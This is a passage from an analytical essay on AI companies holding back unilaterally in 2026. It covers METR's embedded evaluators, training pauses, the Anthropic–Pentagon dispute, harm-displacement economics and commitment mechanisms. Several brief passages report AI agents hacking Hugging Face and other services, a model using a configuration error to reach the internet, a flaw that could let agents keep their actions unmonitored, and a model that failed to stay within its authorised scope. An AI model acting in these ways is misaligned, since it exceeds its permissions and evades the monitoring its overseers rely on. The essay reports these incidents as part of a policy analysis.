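| Ongoing access for a team of outsiders | Six staff with company hardware and office space |
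| Access like an employee's | Internal systems roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, without customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| Power to verify practices and report incidents | The right to publish on risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic has no veto but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute in public |
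| Help in assessing how models are trained | Some insight into training, with architecture normally off limits |

thezvi complains that the companies are not providing the full employee-like access they promised, because they have intellectual property to protect. For Anthropic this is partly right. Plenty of employees at any company can't read customer data or legal advice, so those exclusions are compatible with the promise. The exclusion of model architecture matters more, because an evaluator who doesn't know how a model is built will find it harder to judge how it was trained. Anthropic worries about leaks, since the evaluators may also work for its competitors. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that the company generally tries to share architecture, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it, and that METR staff on other projects with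 Anthropic can't see the embedded team's work.

METR is the only evaluator with this much access. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), organisations in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need the company's approval to publish. Reuters reported days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. Anthropic apparently gave up much of that control during its talks with METR.

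Six people also can't check much. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security consultant Jacob Krell calls the arrangement a pilot. Anthropic compares it to bank supervision, but Krell points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. The companies also choose their own evaluators. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told the Associated Press that such audits remain "company-controlled" until the measures are settled and public.

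The access still seems to be real. The Associated Press reports that METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff, and in November published an estimate that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. That finding was awkward for a company calling for a slower pace. But the improvement on earlier arrangements was smaller than the announcement may suggest. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains that Anthropic had already shared unredacted drafts with METR.

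OpenAI has shown less evidence of following through. In mid-October UA.News, relaying TechCrunch, still described its version as a promise. The best evidence of outside access is a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, described in The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The reviewers found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched those that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this. They must have had considerable access to find such flaws, but a pilot review is temporary, and Altman had promised to match an arrangement in which the evaluators stay. OpenAI made that promise at once, but the public evidence doesn't yet establish that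 it has kept it.

### The pauses of August and September

OpenAI was the first to pause. On 18 August, it announced that it had stopped some training for two weeks after its models hacked Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune (2026). The pause covered reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, on the latest models it intended to release, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI also said that many workloads involving its Astra models would stay paused until they met a stricter security standard.

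This slowed particular projects more than research as a whole. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI ran more experiments per researcher in mid-August than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. Many of these experiments were presumably small, and AI agents now do much of the work. But a rival looking at OpenAI's overall output in those weeks would have had little reason to think the company was falling behind.

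*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic then became the second leading company to reveal a pause in some of its advanced training. Anthropic may have been following OpenAI, but its own models had been involved in similar, less severe incidents, which gave it the same reason to stop. Amodei later wrote that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. If Anthropic was already doing so, it was responding more to the incident than to OpenAI's pause. The date a company reveals a pause is also a poor guide to when it decided to pause.

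OpenAI stopped again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. It paused training its most capable models for 11 days. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

| Period in 2026 | OpenAI | Rivals |
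|---|---|---|
| August | Pauses some reinforcement learning for two weeks | Anthropic reveals a partial pause of its own around the end of the month |
| 20 September to 1 October | Pauses training of its most capable models | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, and Google announces Gemini 4 Argon |
| October and most of November | Resumes training | Google releases four Gemini 4 models |
| 30 November | Proposes shared limits on superintelligence | Anthropic announces a six-week delay and pauses general releases of frontier models |

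Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, about three days before OpenAI disclosed its pause, so it can't have been deliberately ignoring the pause. Google's announcement came after the disclosure, on 30 September, but a company can't rearrange a major launch in five days, and OpenAI hadn't asked it to. Osgood's rules for GRIT tell the first mover to announce each step in advance and invite a response. OpenAI did neither, because it was repairing its own security.

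OpenAI ended its September pause on 1 October, when it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It did not announce this until 23 October, so a rival that had agreed to hold back for as long as OpenAI did could have waited three weeks longer than OpenAI. Releasing GPT-6.1 Astra was a separate decision from resuming training.

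Google does not seem to have slowed down. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article about Anthropic's plans, says that the last of the four Gemini 4 models came out on 18 November and that Google claimed first place for it on an index of coding agents. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI later said its pause had hurt it competitively. OpenAI also said it had to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards, which puts it in the position of a developer in the assurance game that tests without knowing what its rival will do.

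### The "race to the top"

Amodei has a theory of why rivals should follow, which he calls the "race to the top". It relies mainly on pressure from recruits who choose Anthropic because of a particular practice and say so to the companies they turned down. Customers and the press sometimes apply the same pressure. Other companies can also adopt safety techniques that the first mover publishes, and its reports on risk help the public oversee the whole industry.

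A small example suggests when this should work. Two companies compete for 200 researchers a year, each worth 1 to the company that hires them. If only one company has a certain safety practice, 20 of the researchers will join it. Otherwise, those 20 split evenly. The practice costs 4 a year. The table shows a company's gain or loss compared with neither company having the practice.

| | Rival has the practice | Rival doesn't |
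|---|---|---|
| Company has the practice | −4 | 6 |
| Company doesn't | −10 | 0 |

Each company does better with the practice whatever its rival does, so both adopt it and end up 4 worse off than if neither had. This is another prisoner's dilemma, except that here the companies are stuck with the careful choice, because neither can drop the practice without losing 10 in recruits.

If the practice cost 15 instead, the top row would read −15 and −5, and neither company would adopt it. So the race to the top should spread any practice that costs a rival less than the recruits and customers it would otherwise lose. This fits the record quite well, since publishing a framework is cheap and six evaluators need only laptops and desks, while a long pause could lose a company its place in the market. Anthropic made much the same prediction about pauses in June 2026, conceding that a pause by one company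 would mostly give the lead to whoever kept going, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. Quartz (2026) adds that Anthropic wanted several laboratories, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions and to be able to verify that the others had stopped.

There is little evidence that competition for recruits makes rivals copy a first mover. Amodei says that other companies become interested "almost without fail" once a few candidates have cited a practice as their reason for choosing a competitor, but he names neither the practices nor the companies. Government pressure would also lead to easy practices spreading and difficult ones not, because officials can get agreement on the easy ones more readily. Applicants can easily find out whether a company has a safety framework but probably won't read the exceptions in its footnotes,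 so a rival can win them back by copying the document without the difficult parts.

### What Anthropic did in November, and how OpenAI answered

In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei announced several steps that Anthropic was taking alone. Besides the six-week delay, the pause in general releases and the 14-day wait before a new frontier model can help to build more capable ones, Parekh lists these:

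- Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving over 100 more, including several of its most senior capabilities researchers.
- It had set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.
- It had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems, with its models doing much of the finding.

Amodei describes these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. This makes them easier for a rival to match, since the rival can stop too, but it also gives the rival less to rely on.

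The 14-day wait has attracted the most criticism. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the point at which Anthropic loses control. The waits would then add 84 days, whereas the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would add 360 to 540. Häggström objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait without guarantees that competitors will do the same. The actual delay may be shorter than 84 days, because a wait adds nothing if Anthropic would have spent those two weeks testing the model anyway. But a short wait is useful as a demonstration, since a rival could easily copy it and an agreement could lengthen it later.

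Anthropic announced a new delay that day, but OpenAI, which had already taken a pause, did not. A few hours after the essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published one of their own. Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026) reports that they want limits on how far AI systems can exceed human intelligence, and think the limits could rise as safety measures and human abilities improve. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* says they also called for common standards, so that companies that take longer to test and secure their systems don't lose out to faster ones. Anthropic also asked for rules that would bind everybody.

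OpenAI also influenced Amodei. It proposed measuring capabilities partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and published its own models' results. Amodei credited OpenAI for this in his essay. If rivals agreed on such a measure, each could see more easily whether the others were slowing down. For now, though, the scores would be weak evidence. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that they are hard to compare between laboratories and miss the gains from step-by-step reasoning, and outsiders can't verify the figures OpenAI published.

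### Does the leader gain by asking others to slow down?

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects that Amodei's plan would have a handful of powerful laboratories in one country agree on standards and speed limits for everyone. He particularly dislikes the idea of an antitrust waiver to allow this. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, similarly argues that rules for companies that can afford large legal teams let incumbents shut others out.

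Le Pogam's version is weaker, because the proposed law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and Argil isn't one. Gomez has a commercial interest of his own, but he is right that a slowdown binding everyone equally can favour the leader. Suppose the leader is three months ahead and every company slows to half its speed. A follower then needs six months to reach the leader's present position, so the leader has the best product for twice as long.

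A delay that the leader takes alone has the opposite effect, because its rivals catch up while it waits. The charge of self-interest is therefore much more convincing against Anthropic's proposals for law than against its six-week delay. Outside observers have not always separated the two. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* describes readings of the September essay that range from marketing before a stock market listing to a plan that goes nowhere near far enough. It also quotes the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, which called the essay an attempt to "curb" China's AI development. Amodei had made that reading easier by asking, in the same plan, for both cooperation with China and tighter limits on its access to chips. Soviet officials had less reason for suspicion when they dismissed Nixon's renunciation as a trick.

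A different objection is that Anthropic creates some of the pressure it wants to relieve. Amodei accepts that there is a "real tension" because the race to the top works better for a leading company, but staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. He believes Anthropic's record justifies the strategy, and says the company has many times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. thezvi replies that Anthropic's racing leads others to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety practices, which is a bad trade if the best practices are still inadequate.

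The net effect is unknown because nobody can observe how fast OpenAI and Google would have moved without Anthropic. METR's estimate gives some idea of the scale. If Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as a year ago but loses six weeks out of 52, it still advances about 1.8 times as fast over the year. This calculation treats the delay as a complete stop, but the delay affects only the first stage of training for one model. METR's estimate also covers only well-specified tasks. A competitor that noticed both the delay and the acceleration would probably conclude that it still had to hurry.

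## Who bears the cost of holding back?

When a company withholds a product, some of its customers buy from a rival instead and the rest go without. Displacement is the share of the lost business that goes to rivals, and it largely determines who bears the loss.

The first mover's investors lose the profit from the lost sales, although the rise in Anthropic's share price on the day of its November delay suggests they don't always expect a loss. Staff who hold shares lose too, and some see months of work shelved. Both groups at least chose to invest in or work for the company. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh other goals against profit, and investors know this when they buy.

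Customers have less say than the company in whether it holds back a product. When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, everybody except its selected partners had to wait. Holding back a product also affects people who would have benefited without buying it, such as patients whose doctors would have used it.

Suppose an AI system would prevent 1,000 deaths a year, and its developer delays it by six weeks to fix a fault with a 1 in 500 chance of causing an accident that kills 100,000 people. About 115 people die whom the system would have saved during the delay, but fixing the fault prevents 200 deaths on average. In 499 cases out of 500, though, there would have been no accident, so the delay saves nobody to offset those 115 deaths. Even in the remaining case, the people it saves never find out, so the company can expect more complaints than thanks.

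### When does withholding a product reduce harm?

Suppose a first mover withholds 100 units of use. Each unit of its product carries an expected harm of 2, and each unit of a more careless rival's product carries 5. Before the refusal, the expected harm is 200. Afterwards, a share d of the use moves to the rival and causes harm of 500d. The change is therefore

500d − 200 = 100(5d − 2),

and withholding reduces harm only when d is below 0.4.

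| | 10% switch | 40% switch | 90% switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| First mover's lost sales | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Rival's extra sales | 10 | 40 | 90 |
| Use that nobody supplies | 90 | 60 | 10 |
| Change in expected harm | −150 | 0 | +250 |

The first mover loses the same amount in every column. As displacement rises, the rest of the cost moves from customers to bystanders.

The threshold is the first mover's harm per unit divided by the rival's. If the first mover's product were twice as safe, with an expected harm of 1, the threshold would fall to 20%. If it were as dangerous as the rival's, withholding it could never increase harm. So a more careful company is more likely to increase harm by leaving the market, which is one reason Alexander wants careful companies to stay in the race.

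The calculation so far ignores the product's benefits. If each unit brings a benefit of 1, whoever supplies it, the threshold falls from 40% to 25%. If the benefit is more than 2, the first mover's product does more good than harm, and withholding it permanently makes people worse off at any level of displacement. The company would then need another justification for holding back, such as using a delay to make the product safer.

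The sum also leaves out effects that could be larger than anything in it. A leader that holds back may delay the whole field, because rivals often copy its research. A delay would give everyone more time to prepare but would also postpone the benefits. Holding back may also change the rules, since legislators may take a company more seriously after it has given up revenue, or less seriously once it has fallen behind.

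Third, the refusal can change how the rival serves its existing customers. Suppose the rival already has 200 units of business, also at a harm of 5 each. If the refusal leads it to test more, and its harm per unit falls from 5 to 4, total harm falls unless all of the first mover's customers switch. If the rival instead rushes to win those customers, and its harm per unit rises to 6, total harm rises as soon as any of them switch. A fairly small change in the rival's conduct can therefore matter more than how many customers switch.

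### How much moves elsewhere: the evidence from carbon

Nobody has good measurements of displacement between AI companies, but economists have spent decades estimating a similar effect for pollution. When some countries cut their emissions, other countries' emissions can rise as a result, and "carbon leakage" is that rise as a share of the cut. Hoel's model of unilateral cuts predicts some leakage, but not how much.

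A leakage rate is a ratio of tonnes of carbon, so it already accounts for foreign factories being dirtier. The share of use that moves to the rival, d, does not. In the example above, the figure equivalent to a leakage rate is the harm the rival adds divided by the harm the first mover removes, or 5d/2. A unilateral cut backfires only when leakage exceeds 100%. A leakage rate of 14% would correspond to only about 6% of the use moving to the rival.

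Most estimates of leakage are far below 100%. Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion pooled 25 studies in 2014, most of them computer simulations, and found typical leakage of 5% to 25%, with an average of 14%. When countries also taxed the carbon in their imports, the average fell to 6%. Studies of actual policies have often found even less. Helene Naegele and Aleksandar Zaklan found no evidence of leakage in trade flows under the European Union's emissions trading system, and Antoine Dechezleprêtre and colleagues found none within multinational companies. But carbon was cheap for much of the period they studied, and Europe gave many factories free permits, so a stricter policy might have driven more production abroad. Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr did find that the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, raised the carbon contained in imports from countries without a Kyoto target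 by about 8%.

In a 2005 simulation by Mustafa Babiker, leakage reached 130%, so the cuts increased world emissions. This estimate is an outlier, but it is the one that should worry an AI company most. Babiker got it by assuming that energy-intensive industries have large economies of scale and that buyers don't care which country a product comes from. These assumptions may suit AI better than steel. Training a model is extremely expensive, but serving one more customer is cheap, and many customers can switch models by changing some software. A rival steelmaker has to build a plant to supply new customers. A shortage of computing capacity could still stop an AI rival from taking all of the first mover's customers.

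Oil is a closer match because the first mover is a producer withholding supply. In their 2014 analysis of the Keystone XL pipeline, Peter Erickson and Michael Lazarus estimated that each extra barrel produced would raise world consumption by about 0.6 barrels and displace about 0.4 barrels from other producers. By the same reasoning, other producers would replace about 0.4 of each barrel withheld. Like d, this figure counts units, and it happens to equal the threshold in the example. Withholding oil would still cut emissions, because other producers' oil rarely emits two and a half times as much per barrel as the oil withheld.

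### Anthropic's limits on military use

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that always prohibited both uses. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept these two. They existed only in the contract, because Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude or enforce them technically.

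This refusal was much narrower than Google's withdrawal from Project Maven, since Anthropic wanted to go on working for the military. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that today's models were too unreliable to control them. He objected to surveillance because the law had not caught up with AI. The government can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine these into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

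On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk" or force it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused two days later. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The formal designation of 3 March was narrower, and excluded Anthropic from supplying national security systems. The law behind it concerns adversaries who might sabotage such systems. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, the government had never publicly used it against a company.

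### Who took the work, and who lost it?

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. On 1 May the department cleared eight companies to deploy AI on its classified networks, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). They were Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, SpaceX and the startup Reflection. Some of them would probably have won this work anyway, but the department clearly had plenty of alternatives.

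It is harder to tell whether the two uses Anthropic refused also moved to OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* allows "all lawful purposes" but describes the company's own red lines. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Inside OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI* lists them as mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The first two closely match Anthropic's. If OpenAI can enforce them, the Pentagon's business moved, but the refused uses did not move to OpenAI. In a memo to staff that leaked in March, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, apologised for the memo's tone and said it did not reflect his considered views.

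Outsiders know even less about the other seven contracts. In its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), Senator Warren's office complained that the department had released no meaningful information about their guardrails. The department needs only one willing supplier. If each of the eight had an independent 20% chance of allowing a refused use, the chance that at least one did would be 83%.

The losses reached well beyond the two parties, as the California court's order shows.

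| Who | What they lost or feared losing |
|---|---|
| Federal agencies | Access to Claude, at the Treasury, the State Department and many others. One nuclear agency told its teams to pause work that used it |
| Contractors | Contracts and partnerships, plus the expense of rebuilding products that relied on Claude |
| Other customers | Certainty. More than 100 business customers asked Anthropic what the dispute meant for them |
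| Anthropic and its investors | By the company's estimate, 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026 |
| AI researchers | Freedom to speak. A group of 38 people from major AI companies said the government's actions would chill professional debate |

Anthropic's revenue figures are its own forecast of what would happen if the measures stood, and a preliminary injunction on 26 March limited the damage. At least one partner, which was paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year, had already replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its work with the US Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic's staff presumably bore some of the losses through their shares. The company also took on some of its customers' costs by offering the department Claude at a nominal price, with help from its engineers, until the department could switch.

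Most of these costs came from the government's reaction. Judge Lin (2026) made clear in the injunction that the department was free to move to other AI suppliers. If it had done only that, Anthropic would mainly have lost an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. That averages at most $100 million a year, and "multiple billions" in one year is at least 20 times as much. A first mover that refuses a powerful customer therefore has to consider how that customer might punish it, as well as what the contract is worth. The punishment also hurt contractors who had taken no part in the argument.

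### The government's case

The government argued that a military can't rely on a supplier that reserves a say over lawful operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception to a limit. Anthropic seems to have meant this as a concession, but an officer could reasonably find it alarming during an operation. Michael also said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in one operation, though Amodei told the department the company had no objection.

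Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, makes the argument more moderately. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he thinks a mission-critical supplier creates too much uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses.

In August the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, holding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. The government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could access a deployed model through a "backdoor", and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. The court also doubted that officials really feared sabotage. On 4 March, a day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a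 contract.

In September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon on a parallel designation under a different law. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the department's fear that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the contract allowed. The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but said the law concerned what the company does, not why. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, who argued that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". The ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but does not ban Claude from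 the rest of the government. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic asked the court in October to rehear the case, which was still open in November.

The government has a good argument for choosing another supplier. Elected officials, not Amodei, answer for military decisions, and tests may not reveal everything a model has learned to refuse. But this argument is hard to reconcile with the government's deal with OpenAI. OpenAI supplies its models only through the cloud and runs its own safety software alongside them. It says it can update that software and independently check that nobody crosses its red lines. On paper, this gives OpenAI more technical control over military use than Anthropic had.

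### "If I don't, someone else will"

Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors, and any company considering a refusal can tell itself that another vendor would do the work. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. He accepted that if somebody else really would do exactly the same thing, the direct consequences give no reason to refuse. But he thought people use the excuse too freely, because they overlook side effects and treat very small harms as nothing.

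In Glover's best-known example, 100 bandits raid a village where 100 people are about to eat, each with a bowl of 100 beans. Each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. No villager would notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit can say he has harmed nobody, yet all the villagers go hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for his fraction of the total harm. An AI company whose release adds only slightly to the pressure on its rivals is in much the same position.

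Bernard Williams had already made a different objection to the excuse in 1973. He imagined George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons but is offered a job developing them. If George declines, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the job. In the formula's terms, displacement is 100% and the rival is worse, so George should accept. Williams objected that this treats George as a mere channel for consequences and ignores his special responsibility for what he himself does. A common reply is that by declining, George would keep his own hands clean while the weapons' future victims suffered for it.

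Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm, even if it makes no difference alone. His objection doesn't depend on anyone's integrity. Suppose three companies could each supply a dangerous product, and each is 90% likely to do so if asked. If one refuses, there is still a 99% chance that at least one of the others will agree, so its refusal would change very little. Yet the companies together cause the harm, because nobody would supply the product if all three refused.

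Parfit's point shows why "someone else will" is a poor excuse for a group, but a single company still has to decide what to do when it can't control the others. It should consider how large displacement really is, but its own estimate is suspect because a high one would justify keeping the revenue. The Pentagon dispute gives some reason to doubt that substitution is ever immediate. Trump said the government didn't need Anthropic's technology, but he allowed the department six months to stop using it.

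### Costs for people who had no say

Releasing a risky product endangers bystanders who never agreed to the risk, but withholding it may leave other people without something they need. Many ethicists would consider endangering bystanders worse, since people generally have a stronger claim not to be harmed than to be sold a particular product. This favours holding back when both groups would lose about as much, but not when the people who go without would lose far more.

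The case for holding back is weaker once customers depend on the product. A contractor who built a service around Claude may have to start again, while someone who never had it has lost only an opportunity. A company can reduce this burden by stating its limits before customers commit and by helping them leave. Anthropic did both, and its two limits had been in the terms from the beginning, but it could not protect contractors from Hegseth's order.

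A more political objection to Amodei's argument about surveillance is that he wanted to prevent something he acknowledged might be legal, though voters never chose him to correct the law. But Anthropic was deciding only what it would supply, and Congress remained free to permit or prohibit the surveillance. The objection would be stronger if Anthropic were the only possible supplier, because its refusal would then work like a ban. When other suppliers can easily replace a company, its refusal is less effective but easier to defend as a private choice.

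### Does a refusal backed by calls for regulation hurt smaller rivals?

When one company alone refuses business, it helps smaller rivals by releasing customers to them. Startups can benefit too, as Reflection did when it became one of the eight Pentagon suppliers. A law that makes every company adopt the first mover's practice hurts smaller rivals if much of the cost of compliance is fixed. If the required testing and paperwork cost $20 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.2% of it on compliance, while one with $50 million would spend 40%. The larger company could then recover the money it lost by refusing, because some of its competitors would leave the market. Economists call this strategy "raising rivals' costs".

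Small technology suppliers lost business to large ones after the European Union's data protection rules took effect in 2018. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites used about 15% fewer outside suppliers shortly afterwards, and that the market for those suppliers became about 17% more concentrated. The rules were not necessarily a mistake, since people may value the extra privacy.

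Legislators can exempt small companies, and California's law on frontier AI reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Such exemptions answer much of the complaint against Anthropic, as long as the laws it supports have similar thresholds. But they also create a new form of displacement, because customers who dislike the regulated product can move to an exempt company. If that company's product is two and a half times as dangerous, the same 40% threshold applies.

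A small company's product can hurt a bystander as badly as a large one's, so size alone is a poor reason to exempt a company from testing. If a government paid for the tests or ran them itself, small companies could meet the same standard and taxpayers would bear the fixed cost. A large company that calls for regulation would be easier to believe if it supported such an arrangement, because it would be giving up the advantage its critics accuse it of seeking.

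## What makes a refusal harder to fake or to abandon?

Anthropic could drop its promise to pause because it had the power to rewrite that promise. A first mover can give up some of that power, but every way of doing so leaves somebody able to undo the commitment.

### Triggers and dates

A developer that only promises to be careful can never clearly break its word, but outsiders can check a commitment with a precise trigger. *AI Pacing Agreements*, the law firm Holland & Knight's guide to Amodei's September plan, gives this example: once a model can exploit software vulnerabilities on its own at a certain success rate, its developer must obtain specified safety certifications before going further.

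A refusal that takes effect at a set trigger depends on the test for that trigger, which the developer usually runs. Suppose the trigger is a 50% success rate on 100 tasks and the model's true rate is 52%. The model will score below 50% about 31% of the time by chance. A developer that can run the test three times and report the lowest score will avoid the trigger about 67% of the time without faking any results. An outside tester who allows only one attempt prevents the developer from choosing among scores. But the developer can still redefine the trigger, as Anthropic did with its self-improvement threshold.

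Dates are simpler, but outsiders must be able to see the event they govern. Anthropic put off its next training run until January, but Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that smaller in-house research continued. A rival would have to tell a small experiment from the start of the real run. The 14-day wait is even harder to check. It begins when training finishes, which only Anthropic knows, and it covers only research meant to make the next generation more capable. During the wait, Anthropic can still use the model for safety and security research if it has judged the model safe to use internally, so whether a particular use breaks the commitment may depend on the researcher's purpose.

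Anthropic can also end either measure at any time. Under the law Amodei proposes, a regulator could extend the 60 to 90 days, but a company could not shorten them.

### Money or rights at stake

A company could deposit money with a third party and lose it if it broke its word. Patell and Guest found this kind of signal, called a reducible cost, promising for states. The deposit has to exceed the company's gain from cheating divided by the chance of getting caught. If skipping a delay is worth $2 billion and outsiders would notice half the time, the deposit has to be more than $4 billion.

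The contract also has to treat weakening the promise as breaking it. Otherwise the company can do what Anthropic did and revise its policy before the obligation applies. Somebody independent has to decide whether a breach has occurred. The choice of who receives the money also matters, because a rival would have a reason to allege breaches, and losing the money to a charity the company already supports would be less painful. American courts generally refuse to enforce contract clauses whose only purpose is to punish, so lawyers would have to design the arrangement carefully.

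Some companies already accept a mild version of this. A borrower that issues sustainability-linked bonds pays more interest if it misses an environmental target. The Italian power company Enel missed its 2023 emissions target and had to pay an extra quarter of a percentage point on several of its bonds. The same increase on $10 billion of debt would be $25 million a year, which is far too little to make an AI company accept a long pause. But the increase was automatic, so Enel couldn't avoid it by editing its policy.

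Developers can also adopt a "windfall clause", a promise to share very large profits with society, which leaves them less to gain by cutting corners to come first. In the test-or-skip game, giving away half of everything above 6 would cut the payoff for skipping alone from 8 to 7. That reduces the temptation without removing it, since testing still yields only 6. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* notes that the clause would also need a lot of new legal infrastructure.

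Finally, a company could let customers cancel without a fee if it stops testing. This lets many customers enforce the commitment at little expense, but it works only if they care about the testing more than they like the product.

### Boards that can block a release

A charter or a board can give the power to stop a release to people whose pay doesn't depend on sales. At OpenAI, a safety committee of the nonprofit parent has this power. The attorneys general of California and Delaware secured OpenAI's agreement to it when the company restructured in 2025, so OpenAI can't easily abolish it alone.

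But members who can block a release don't have to, and a rival can't tell how willing they are. Boards also depend on the people they oversee. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. This showed that a board with full legal authority can lose to employees who side with the chief executive, although the dispute wasn't about blocking a particular release.

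Shareholders may also be able to undo the arrangement. When Anthropic described its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, it said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent. That is a reasonable precaution against bad trustees, but it makes the Trust less able to protect a promise that investors strongly oppose.

More modest procedures are easier to keep. Anthropic's policy gives staff an anonymous channel for reporting violations and requires a third party to review the company's procedural compliance every year. Williams and Freund suggest also requiring board approval for every release above a certain capability level. A careless board would still approve, but its members would be on record as having approved the release.

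### Laws that enforce a company's own policy

California's attorney general enforces SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 (Morrison Foerster, 2025). The law requires a large developer to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework, and the developer can face a penalty for failing to follow it. A company can't appoint a public prosecutor to enforce its own promises. New York's RAISE Act is similar, while the European Union also imposes duties that don't depend on what a company has promised.

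| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU rules for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in late 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Duties apply since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| Main duty | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report serious incidents | Much the same, with incident reports due within 72 hours | Assess and reduce "systemic" risks from the most capable models |
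| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

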